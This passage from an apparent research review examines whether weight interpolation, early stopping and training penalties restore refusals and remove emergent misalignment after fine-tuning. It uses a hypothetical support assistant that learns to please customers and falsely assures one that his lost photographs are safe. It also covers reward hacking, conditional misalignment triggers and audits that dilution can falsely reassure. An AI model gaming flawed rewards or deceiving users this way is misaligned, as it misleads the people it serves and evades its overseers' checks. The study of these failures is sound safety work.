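The robot results suggest that a weak original should make averaging less useful. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, provide a related test. One of the methods they tried on CLIP is Mixout, which randomly replaces some weights with their original values during training and so pulls the model back toward its starting point. They tested it on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in different styles, on variants of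 ImageNet, and on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. CLIP recognises the DomainNet pictures well but does badly on iWildCam. The scores under distribution shift were:

| Method | DomainNet | ImageNet variants | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 70.1 | 59.1 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 54.4 | 32.9 |
| Five fine-tuned models averaged | 65.0 | 60.0 | 37.6 |

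Mixout scored 5.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet and 3.5 points lower on iWildCam. That fits the idea that a weak original model helps little. But Mixout also scored 2.1 points lower on the ImageNet variants, where the original model was strong, so the original model's quality can't fully explain the results. Mixout acts during training, so these results are only indirect evidence about interpolation after training.

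Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested a modified method whose reference point gradually moves from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. Moving the reference more slowly helped on DomainNet, but on iWildCam, moving it too slowly lowered scores on both familiar and unfamiliar cameras.

They also ran a preliminary language experiment, which is closer to the problem of a misleading cue. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic online comments and measured its accuracy on the demographic group for which it did worst. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.6%, the average of five models 62.5%, and Mixout 67.6%. The averaged model's score is consistent with the variance account, which predicts that averaging does little about a weakness all five models share. Mixout's gain is harder to explain, because the original BERT had not learned to judge toxicity.

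Interpolation itself did less well in speech recognition. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Turkish recordings and interpolated the resulting model with the original at α values from 0.3 to 0.7. On a test set from one of the training sources, the fine-tuned model did better than every mixture, and error rose steadily as the mixture moved toward the original.

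That test favours the fine-tuned model, whose error rate was 17.06% against the original's 20.28%. The fairer comparison uses recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences, which came from a separate source and which Gündüz kept out of the training data. The percentages of words wrong there were:

| Model | Word error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.26 |
| Fine-tuned | 8.34 |
| Best mixture of the two (α = 0.7) | 8.32 |
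| Average of three checkpoints from fine-tuning | 8.16 |

The mixture did not improve on the original, but fine-tuning had barely reduced performance on these recordings, so interpolation had little to recover. Even the averaged checkpoints' advantage over the original was too small to distinguish from chance.

An earlier fine-tuned model had lost much more. It ranked first on several tests on a public leaderboard, but across 20 combinations of noise and audio compression it got 13.49% of words wrong, compared with 10.92% for the original model. Gündüz averaged it with a second model fine-tuned from it, which had an error rate of 13.11%. The averaged model's error rate was 13.13%, so averaging recovered almost none of the lost performance. This fits the variance account, which predicts that averaging cancels little error when both models have the same weakness. Gündüz did not try interpolating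 the earlier model with the original, which would have been a better test of recovery.

The study also shows that the choice of test data can hide such a loss. On an internal test drawn from the same sources as the training data, another fine-tuned model had a lower error rate than its original (7.52% versus 8.00%). On the recordings with noise and compression, it was 1.32 percentage points worse than the original. A computer maker that chose α using held-out support conversations could be misled in the same way.

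### Averaging and flawed rewards

If the reward is flawed, a model can raise its score by exploiting the flaw. Ramé and colleagues developed several methods that use averaging when training on rewards. One of them, WARM, averages reward models, as discussed earlier. This reduces the models' separate errors, but Hahm and colleagues later found that it can keep a bias the models share.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate model on each of several rewards, starting from the same weights, and then mixes the models in chosen proportions. The computer maker could train one assistant on customer ratings and another on whether technicians confirmed that the fault was fixed. If the first assistant learned to mislead customers, the company could reduce its share of the mixture without finding every reply that exploited the ratings. This works only if the second reward doesn't have the same flaw.

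*WARP*, from 2024, averages the assistants' weights at three stages. During reinforcement learning, it penalises outputs that differ from those of a moving average of the model. It then merges several separately trained models and interpolates the result back toward their common starting point, from which the procedure can repeat. It achieved higher rewards than ordinary training for the same amount of change in the model's outputs. That is useful if the reward is sound, but it does not show that the model exploits a flawed reward less. If customer ratings favour false reassurance, the higher reward could mean more false reassurance.

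Interpolating back toward the original can still help if the harm from exploitation grows slowly at first and then overtakes the benefit of training. For example, if the benefit is 10α and the harm is 12α², the fully fine-tuned assistant has a net value of −2, while a mixture with α of about 0.42 has a net value of about 2.1. If the harm is 12α instead, every mixture is worse than the original. The company couldn't tell which case applied from the size of the reward alone.

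### Why a retained ability is not a retained goal

Several of the theories' predictions held for abilities. The averaged robot policies and reasoning models combined strengths from both parent models, as CLIP had done, and interpolating robot policies was more useful when the original model was better trained. Averaging the two Turkish speech recognisers did not fix a weakness they shared. These results support the theories' practical advice but do not establish which theory is right, because lower random error and a wider mix of features could each explain most of the gains.

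The whiteboard task shows why success at a task is weak evidence about a goal. Yadav and colleagues gave a trial 0.2 if the arm picked up the eraser, 0.8 if it made the wiping motion, and 1 only if it erased at least 90% of the text. An average of 80% over ten trials could come from eight clean boards and two complete failures, or from ten trials in which the arm wiped without removing enough of the text. The first would fit a policy directed at a clean board, and the second would fit one that imitates the demonstrated motion. Telling these policies apart would require trials in which the usual motion doesn't clean the board.

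Better abilities can also serve a proxy goal. If interpolation restores an assistant's knowledge of disk recovery but leaves its tendency to please, the assistant would score better on technical questions, but it might also give a more detailed and convincing false assurance that the photographs are safe.

The mixture that is best for abilities may contain too much fine-tuning to preserve the intended goal. In the robot simulator, the fine-tuned weights made up 70% to 90% of the best mixtures. In the earlier two-reply example, the mixture began to mislead the customer once α passed 0.25, or 0.5 in the most favourable version. A company that copied the robots' mixing ratios could keep the new skill and the old abilities but release an assistant that lies about the disk.

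## Do learned dispositions return when a narrow fine-tune is diluted?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can weaken this disposition even when the task data contain nothing harmful. The original model still refuses, so interpolating the fine-tuned weights back toward the original weights might restore the refusals and keep the new skill. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three chat models.

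### Refusals after task fine-tuning

The researchers trained adapters for each of three models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-2B-It and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They then interpolated between the original and fine-tuned weights at nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the value that scored best on held-out data from the task, without using any harmful requests to choose it.

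To measure safety, they gave each model 520 harmful instructions from a collection called AdvBench and 330 from another called HEx-PHI. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was harmful. For Llama, the task scores and the percentages of HEx-PHI instructions that drew a harmful answer were:

| Task | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
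|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tools | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The reasoning score is accuracy, and the code score is the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts. The other two scores measure how closely answers resemble reference answers, from 0 to 100.

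On every task, the interpolated Llama gave fewer harmful answers than the fine-tuned one and did slightly better at the task. Interpolation undid 92% of the increase in harmful answers on the medical task, 71% on code, 54% on reasoning and 45% on tools. Fine-tuning usually increased harmful answers less in Gemma and Qwen, so there was less to undo. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, interpolation lowered the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI in ten and raised it in two, both of them tool use. The task score was higher than the fine-tuned model's in nine combinations and slightly lower in three.

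Interpolation reduced the rate of harmful answers toward the original model's level but rarely below it. On HEx-PHI, only Qwen's code mixture gave fewer harmful answers than its original model (7.9% against 9.1%), and the fine-tuned model was already at 8.0% before interpolation. This fits the variance account, in which averaging can do little to improve an original model that is already reliable.

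Choosing α by task score turned out to be risky. Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Between models this close the arc is almost straight, so the two methods should produce nearly the same model at the same α. But on the medical task, with α chosen separately for each method, Llama's SLERP mixture gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the HEx-PHI instructions and its linear mixture to 4.1%, while their task scores were 57.9 and 57.4. The most likely explanation is that selecting α on the task data gave a larger value for SLERP. If so, a half-point difference in task score determined whether most of the lost refusals came back.

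In the safety tests, each model also chose its most likely next word at every step. As in the earlier example of an assistant that always gives its most likely reply, this can make retention look complete when the probability of a harmful answer has only partly returned to its original level. The harmful instructions were direct requests, without the tricks people use to get around refusals. Safety did not improve at all in some of HEx-PHI's 11 categories of harm.

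### Why refusals may come back easily

The damage that fine-tuning does to refusals may be shallow. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Its rate of harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge changed much less, falling from 68.6% to 55.0%.

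They then took a version of the model that had received extra safety training and compared each layer's support for words that typically begin a refusal with its support for words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, support for refusing still grew through the later layers, but support for complying grew earlier and reached a higher level, so the model complied.

Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, which suggests that the model didn't have to learn refusal again from nothing. Guo and colleagues also started every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The apology result is weaker evidence that the model kept its tendency to refuse, because text that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal even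 if that tendency is gone.

Their results suggest why interpolation restores refusals, although they didn't test it. If fine-tuning adds a tendency to comply without removing the tendency to refuse, shrinking the fine-tuning change makes the model refuse again well before α reaches 0. This case best fits the feature-diversity account, in which useful cues survive but other cues outweigh them.

It also means that the return of refusals is weak evidence about goals. The first few words of an answer largely determine whether it is a refusal, while whether an assistant is trying to solve a customer's problem affects everything it tells him. An assistant could refuse to explain how to build a weapon and still assure the owner of the failed disk that his photographs are safe.

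### Two behaviours in one adapter

Zhou and Rodolà provide the closest evidence on dispositions other than refusal. They diluted four publicly released adapters and tracked both the harmful advice each had learned to give and the emergent misalignment that came with it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter for bad medical advice and one for risky financial advice.

The comparison uses two question sets that differ only in subject. The general set has eight open questions, on topics such as boredom, ruling the world and a difficult spouse. The narrow set adapts each question to the adapter's field, so "How do I make a quick buck?" comes from a financial adviser. The medical narrow set came with the released adapters. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial one by the same rule, before scoring any answers.

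A language model then scored every answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate was the share of coherent answers whose alignment score was below a cut-off. Each setting in the main experiment had about 1,400 coherent answers. A second judge model, from a different developer, agreed well with the first on 621 answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers.

The models without adapters scored zero on both sets, so the retention figures needed no correction for a starting score. In the main experiment, the second, rescaled adapter in each blend had learned a harmless, unrelated task. At a dilution of 0.4, this adapter supplies 40% of the blend, and the misaligned adapter's share, α, is 0.6.

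### Broad misalignment fades first

At a dilution of 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter retained 37% of its narrow misalignment but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across the four adapters and seven levels of dilution, narrow retention was significantly higher than broad retention in 22 of 28 settings, and significantly lower in none. Most of the other six were at the ends of the dilution range, where dilution had little effect or had removed both behaviours.

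The heaviest dilutions would also ruin an adapter for its own task, so Zhou and Rodolà separately analysed dilutions from 0.1 to 0.3, where the trained behaviour kept at least half its strength on average. The difference was significant in 11 of those 16 settings. With different cut-offs for the judge's ratings of alignment and coherence, the difference was significant in 19 to 22 of 28 settings, and there were still no reversals.

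The choice of the second adapter could have caused the effect. When Zhou and Rodolà repeated the experiment on the Llama adapters with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter, the difference was significant in 22 of 28 further settings and again never reversed. A random adapter, which has learned nothing at all, gave these percentages:

| Misaligned adapter | Broad misalignment retained | Narrow misalignment retained |
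|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama, financial | 60 | 68 |

The paper labels these rows with a dilution of 0.25 but gives 0.5 in the caption. 0.25 is more plausible, since both behaviours had almost disappeared at 0.5 in the other experiments. For the Qwen medical adapter, the random adapter removed at least as much broad misalignment as the harmless one did at 0.25 (38% remained, against 51%). Dilution can evidently suppress bad behaviour even when the added adapter contains no good behaviour.

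Adding a second adapter, even a random one, changes the weights in a way that interpolation toward the original model does not. The most relevant control for interpolation therefore scales down the misaligned adapter without adding another. Zhou and Rodolà report a result in the same direction for this control, but they give no figures.

Zhou and Rodolà did give figures for a related test, in which they deleted random entries from the adapter's weight change. They used five levels of deletion, three random seeds and both model families. The narrow behaviour kept more of its strength than the broad behaviour in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 24. With 60% of the entries left, the narrow behaviour kept about 30% of its strength on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad behaviour never kept more than about 10%. They conclude that the adapter encodes the narrow behaviour,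 which it was trained on, more redundantly, so it can lose more of its weights before that behaviour disappears.

Keeping the largest quarter of the entries in the weight change and deleting the rest preserved 74% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow misalignment, but keeping a random quarter preserved neither. A developer who deletes small weight changes to remove side effects would therefore probably leave both behaviours mostly intact.

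The experiments rescaled the second adapter for convenience, but a company merging adapters might skip that step. Without rescaling, the mathematics adapter produced the same difference at all five dilutions tested. The retrieval adapter, which strongly aligns the model by itself, removed both behaviours when it made up 10% of the blend. Shrinking the misaligned adapter by a tenth can't explain this, so the retrieval adapter must have counteracted the harmful behaviour. Interpolation adds no second adapter that could have this effect.

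These experiments cover adapters in two harmful domains, on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning also changes parts of the model that these adapters leave unchanged, so interpolating a fully fine-tuned model could produce a different pattern.

### When both ingredients share the behaviour

Broad misalignment is not fragile in every merge. Zhou and Rodolà also blended the medical adapter with the financial one for the same model. The two had learned different harmful tasks but had the same broad misalignment. The percentages of that misalignment retained, next to those from blending with a harmless adapter, were:

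| Dilution | Qwen: misaligned partner | Qwen: harmless partner | Llama: misaligned partner | Llama: harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

For the misaligned partner, 100% retention means the rate given by linear interpolation between the two adapters' own rates. Retention stayed between 83% and 96% over the whole range.

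We would expect this if the two adapters' weight changes share a component, c, that produces the broad misalignment, since averaging keeps a shared component at full size. Blending the medical adapter equally with a harmless one leaves only c/2, which evidently has almost no effect.

In the variance account, c is a bias that both models share, so averaging should preserve it, and it did. The feature-diversity account also predicts that the misalignment will survive, but it gives extra weight to shared features, which suggests that the shared misalignment might grow stronger. Instead, the misalignment weakened slightly, as did the shortcut shared by two BERT models.

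Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in memorized text as well. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were shared by all three. They scored how familiar each text was to a model, where 1 means no more familiar than to the original GPT-2 and lower scores mean more memorization. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. A model made by averaging the three models' weights scored about 0.66 on articles that only one of them had seen, but 0.24 on articles that all three had seen.

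For the computer maker, averaging several assistants that all learned to please customers from the same conversations is like blending two misaligned adapters. Interpolating one assistant with an honest original is more like blending a misaligned adapter with a harmless one, which gives much more reason for hope.

Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether merging could create a behaviour. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One was trained on classification, one on questions about hidden instructions, and a third on both. The oracles then had to find a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and the single-task oracles at most 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles succeeded between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time.

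The best merge therefore beat both of the models it combined, as the feature-diversity account allows, but it fell far short of joint training. This was partly because no weighted sum of the two single-task adapters could reproduce more than 37% of the joint adapter's squared size on Qwen3-8B, or 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Interpolation is even less likely to create a tendency that neither model has, because every mixture lies on one line between the two models.

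### Forgetting planted strings

Interpolation can also remove something that fine-tuning taught directly. Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, fine-tuned an adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on text containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers, then interpolated back toward the original model. The fully fine-tuned model reproduced 97% of the numbers, while the model halfway back to the original (α = 0.5) reproduced none.

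This looks like the steep fall in broad misalignment, but here the behaviour was trained, and in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments the trained behaviour faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. Differences in how strict the tests were may explain part of the contrast. To reveal a planted number, a model must get all 16 digits right. A model that gets each digit right 99.8% of the time produces the whole number about 97% of the time. At 75% per digit, it produces the whole number only 1% of the time, although 75% is still far better than chance. The test for bad medical advice is looser, because thousands of different answers would count as harmful.

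Zero extraction therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten the numbers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) makes a similar point about planted strings in general. How well a model memorizes a secret depends on the text around it, how often it appears and when it appears in training, so a low extraction rate under one test doesn't establish a low risk under another.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model kept anything useful from fine-tuning. The computer maker would want an assistant that forgets one customer's serial number but can still diagnose disks. As α was reduced, loss on held-out text fell from 2.39 for the fully fine-tuned model to 2.20, which matched the original model. This beat Pandey's result from stopping training early, but it was no improvement on the original model by this measure.

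### Can the theories explain the different rates?

Neither theory predicted that broad misalignment would fade faster than narrow misalignment. The simplest version of the variance account treats a weight average like an average of the two models' outputs. If the harmless model gives no misaligned answers, the rates of both kinds of misalignment should then be proportional to α, so at α = 0.6 the medical adapter should have retained 60% of each. It retained 37% of its narrow misalignment and 10% of its broad misalignment.

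The feature-diversity account does better on the narrow behaviour. In its mathematical model, an effect that needs changes to two layers shrinks with α², not α. A separate experiment by Zhou and Rodolà, which compared methods of merging, provides figures for ordinary averaging. In per cent, they were:

| α | α² | Qwen: narrow | Qwen: broad | Llama: narrow | Llama: broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
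| 0.90 | 81 | 85 | 85 | 82 | 63 |
| 0.80 | 64 | 70 | 55 | 69 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 57 | 36 | 53 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 49 | 50 | 34 | 46 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 36 | 28 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Down to α = 0.7, narrow retention stays within about six points of α² on both models. This may be a coincidence, since the second adapter also interferes with the first, and the match no longer holds at α = 0.6. The account also doesn't explain why broad misalignment falls so far below the same curve. Nobody has measured whether broad misalignment depends on changes to more layers, which might explain the gap, though only after the fact.

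A simpler possibility is that dilution shrinks both effects of fine-tuning by the same factor, but the narrow effect was larger to begin with. Suppose a model's score for giving a harmful answer is −5 before fine-tuning, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve turns scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning raises the score by 8 on medical questions (the narrow behaviour), to 3, and by 4.5 on general questions (the broad one), to −0.5. The probabilities of a harmful answer are then 95% and 38%. If dilution scales both increases by 0.6, the scores fall to −0.2 and −2.3, and the probabilities to 45% and 9%. The narrow behaviour therefore retains 47% of its probability before dilution, and the broad one 24%.

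In this example, the narrow behaviour lasts longer because it began on the flat upper part of the curve, where a moderate loss of strength makes little difference. Zhou and Rodolà's explanation, that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, may still be right. But their random deletions also weakened the whole adapter, so the deletions would produce a difference under either explanation. Measuring the scores behind the answers in both the original and diluted models could distinguish between the two explanations.

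The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than purely narrow misalignment, since a more stable solution might be expected to survive dilution better. The two findings are compatible if "stable" describes where training tends to settle, which need not determine which behaviour disappears first when the fine-tune is diluted.

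### How an audit could be falsely reassured

Suppose an adapter gives harmful answers to 40% of general questions and 80% of medical ones. A company suspects it is misaligned, dilutes it by 0.4 and checks the result with general questions. At the retention rates measured for the Qwen medical adapter, dilution would reduce the harmful answers to 4% of general questions and about 30% of medical ones. An audit of 20 general answers would then find no harmful answers 44% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà warn that dilution first removes the broad misalignment that would have alerted an auditor, while the harmful behavior the adapter was trained on remains.

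Their narrow questions may even understate how much broad misalignment is left. The financial adviser's version of "How do I make a quick buck?" tests whether the model gives a harmful answer to a general question that contains a reminder of the training data. It doesn't directly test the risky investment advice that the adapter learned to give. So part of what they call trained behaviour could be broad misalignment that now appears only when the question contains such a reminder.

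Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this kind of dependence after diluting the training data instead of the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they told the model to put its answers in a template that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

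A second experiment used recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Later training on good behaviour reduced the misalignment but did not quite remove it. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers with the code template, at a rate of only 0.41% but about ten times the rate without it.

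Diluting data is different from diluting weights, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test weight interpolation. But in both cases, answers to the questions least like the fine-tuning data are the first to look normal. An auditor of a diluted model should therefore include questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, which for the support assistant means questions from worried customers with broken computers.

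Even an audit that found no misalignment of either kind would not show that the intended goal had returned. Misalignment tests count harmful answers. A model might stop giving these because it has recovered the original model's concern for solving problems, or because the harmful tendency has become too weak to outweigh other tendencies on these questions. The original model's flaws would also return, and the retention figure would count that as a success.

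The support assistant is a harder case because such a test might never detect its proxy goal. There is no reason to expect an assistant that has learned to please customers to recommend crime to a bored user or praise dictators. It could score zero on the general questions before dilution and at every value of α afterwards, and still tell the owner of the failed disk that his photographs are safe.

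## Does interpolation retain more than stopping early or constraining the training?

Interpolating toward the original model restores refusals, but it also shrinks the whole fine-tuning change, which may be the only reason it works. A model whose weights have moved less should behave more like the original, whether its developer averaged the weights, stopped training early, lowered the learning rate or penalised changes to the weights. If these other methods retain as much as interpolation does, the retention is not evidence for a theory specific to averaging.

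The variance account already contains part of this smaller-change explanation. In its equation for interpolation, the bias toward the proxy shrinks because the fine-tuned model has a smaller share in the average, and any other method that shrank the bias equally would work as well. Averaging should also help by cancelling errors or combining features, in which case interpolation would retain more at the same level of task skill. The comparison has to hold skill fixed because any of these methods can retain more by giving up skill. Lin and colleagues found that interpolation had a better trade-off than early stopping and most penalties, but that result is for abilities, so dispositions still need to be tested separately.

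### Why the order of learning matters

Suppose fine-tuning on the support conversations makes two independent changes to the weights, one that adds product knowledge and one that adds a tendency to please. In a simple model with a quadratic loss, training for a time t completes a share 1 − e^(−rt) of each change, where r is the speed at which the model learns it. Let one change be ten times as fast as the other. The table is an illustration, not a published result. It gives the percentage of the pleasing change that remains when each method keeps 86% of the product knowledge:

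| Method | Pleasing learned slowly | Pleasing learned quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 86 | 86 |
| Penalty on squared weight change | 39 | 98 |
| Early stopping | 18 | 100 |

Interpolation shrinks the skill change and the proxy change equally. Early stopping keeps whatever the model learns first, and the penalty has the same effect, but weaker. If the model learned both at the same speed, stopping early would be the same as interpolating. The best method therefore depends on whether the model learns the skill or the proxy first.

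### Stopping early

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein measured this order for emergent misalignment. They trained adapters for 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and matching adapters on secure code. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the results. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

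Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs.

In the affected runs, the models mostly learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For each run, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. Stopping there kept an average of 93% of task performance across the seven affected runs (range 75% to 100%). OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't offer such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

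Training on bad medical advice gave a much worse result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about harm. The support assistant is probably closer to the medical case, because every successful conversation in its training data rewards pleasing the customer. If pleasing customers is also easier to learn than diagnosing disks, stopping early could produce an assistant that tries to please customers but has learned little about diagnosing disks.

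A checkpoint can also pass the test without being safe, because a difference too small to reach significance may still be real. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, deteriorating about as much as its secure-code version.

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave such an improvement without a tradeoff. The two findings are compatible, because a model can have nearly all of a skill while its training loss is still falling. But financial advice may also resemble medical advice more than code, in which case stopping early would help less.

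### Constraining the training

Other defences change the training itself. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five of them:

- A KL penalty raises the loss when the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's on the training examples.
- A feature-distance penalty does the same for the model's internal activity.
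- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training. The weights then have less need to move in that direction, and the developer removes the addition afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. An improved version selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.
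- An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. Bad answers then fit the instruction, so the model has less reason to give them without it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Broad misalignment is the percentage of harmful answers to general questions. Trained misalignment is the percentage on held-out questions from the training field, and here it measures how well the model learned its task. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

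| Training | Broad misalignment | Trained misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random mixed-in examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected mixed-in examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

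The selected examples added 5% to the training data, yet they prevented about 94% of the broad misalignment without weakening the trained behaviour. A uniformly smaller change would not explain this result, because it would weaken both behaviours. The KL penalty's results fit that explanation better, since it prevented most of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the trained behaviour. The feature-distance penalty barely affected either behaviour, so it was probably too weak to test the explanation.

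Kaczér and colleagues also tested how the methods affect learning on harmless tasks. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three harder versions, while the KL penalty kept it at 0% or 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. It may therefore block learning mainly when a task contradicts what the original model does. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but preventive steering at the strength used in the table lowered it to 38.3%.

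The success of the selected examples is unusual. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, tested seven ways of preventing emergent misalignment and similar failures, and found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment. Low misalignment scores on general questions can also hide a problem, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with mixtures of harmful and helpful data. They found the same weakness in inoculation. Models trained with an inoculation prompt passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled it in form, even harmless ones or ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced this effect but did not remove it.

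### Blocking particular features

A KL penalty resists changes of every kind, but in *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) resisted only changes linked to misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into tens of thousands of features. To find those linked to misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared the original model with a version misaligned by training on bad financial advice. They kept the 20 features that passed two tests: strengthening the feature's change made the original misaligned, and reversing it made the misaligned version behave better.

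During fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM penalizes one of these features only if it moves past its level in the original model in the harmful direction. The penalty grows with the square of the excess. Other features can change freely.

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A very strong one lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers at that strength were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for training on other subjects, including health, law and code. Across six subjects, misalignment fell by up to 95%. At a setting that reduced it by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1%.

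Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect, so it matters which changes the training restricts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method, BLOCK-EM, with a KL penalty, inoculation prompts and steering during or after training. BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than any of them at similar task performance, but the comparison did not include interpolation.

Misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the one with the 20 blocked features didn't prevent this. But replacing that layer's activity with the original model's, as the misaligned model wrote each word, removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could control misalignment, and blocking those as well kept the rate lower. The misalignment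 had probably returned through features outside the original 20.

Longer training doesn't always have this result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a single persona direction kept misalignment at 0.024% after a second epoch, compared with 25.3% without the block. Blocking that direction may close off more of the routes to misalignment, or two epochs may be too few for the model to find another route.

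Interpolation has an advantage here because the developer applies it after training has finished, so the model isn't trained to get around it unless someone fine-tunes the mixture again. Interpolation also requires no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. To use BLOCK-EM, the computer maker would need a version of its assistant that already misled customers and a test that detected this, so it would already have to know a good deal about the proxy goal.

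### Effects of length and format

Misalignment scores can depend on details unrelated to a model's values. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* uses Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to examine why studies disagree about whether mixing in other data prevents misalignment. It traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. The standard test uses short questions, and longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment.

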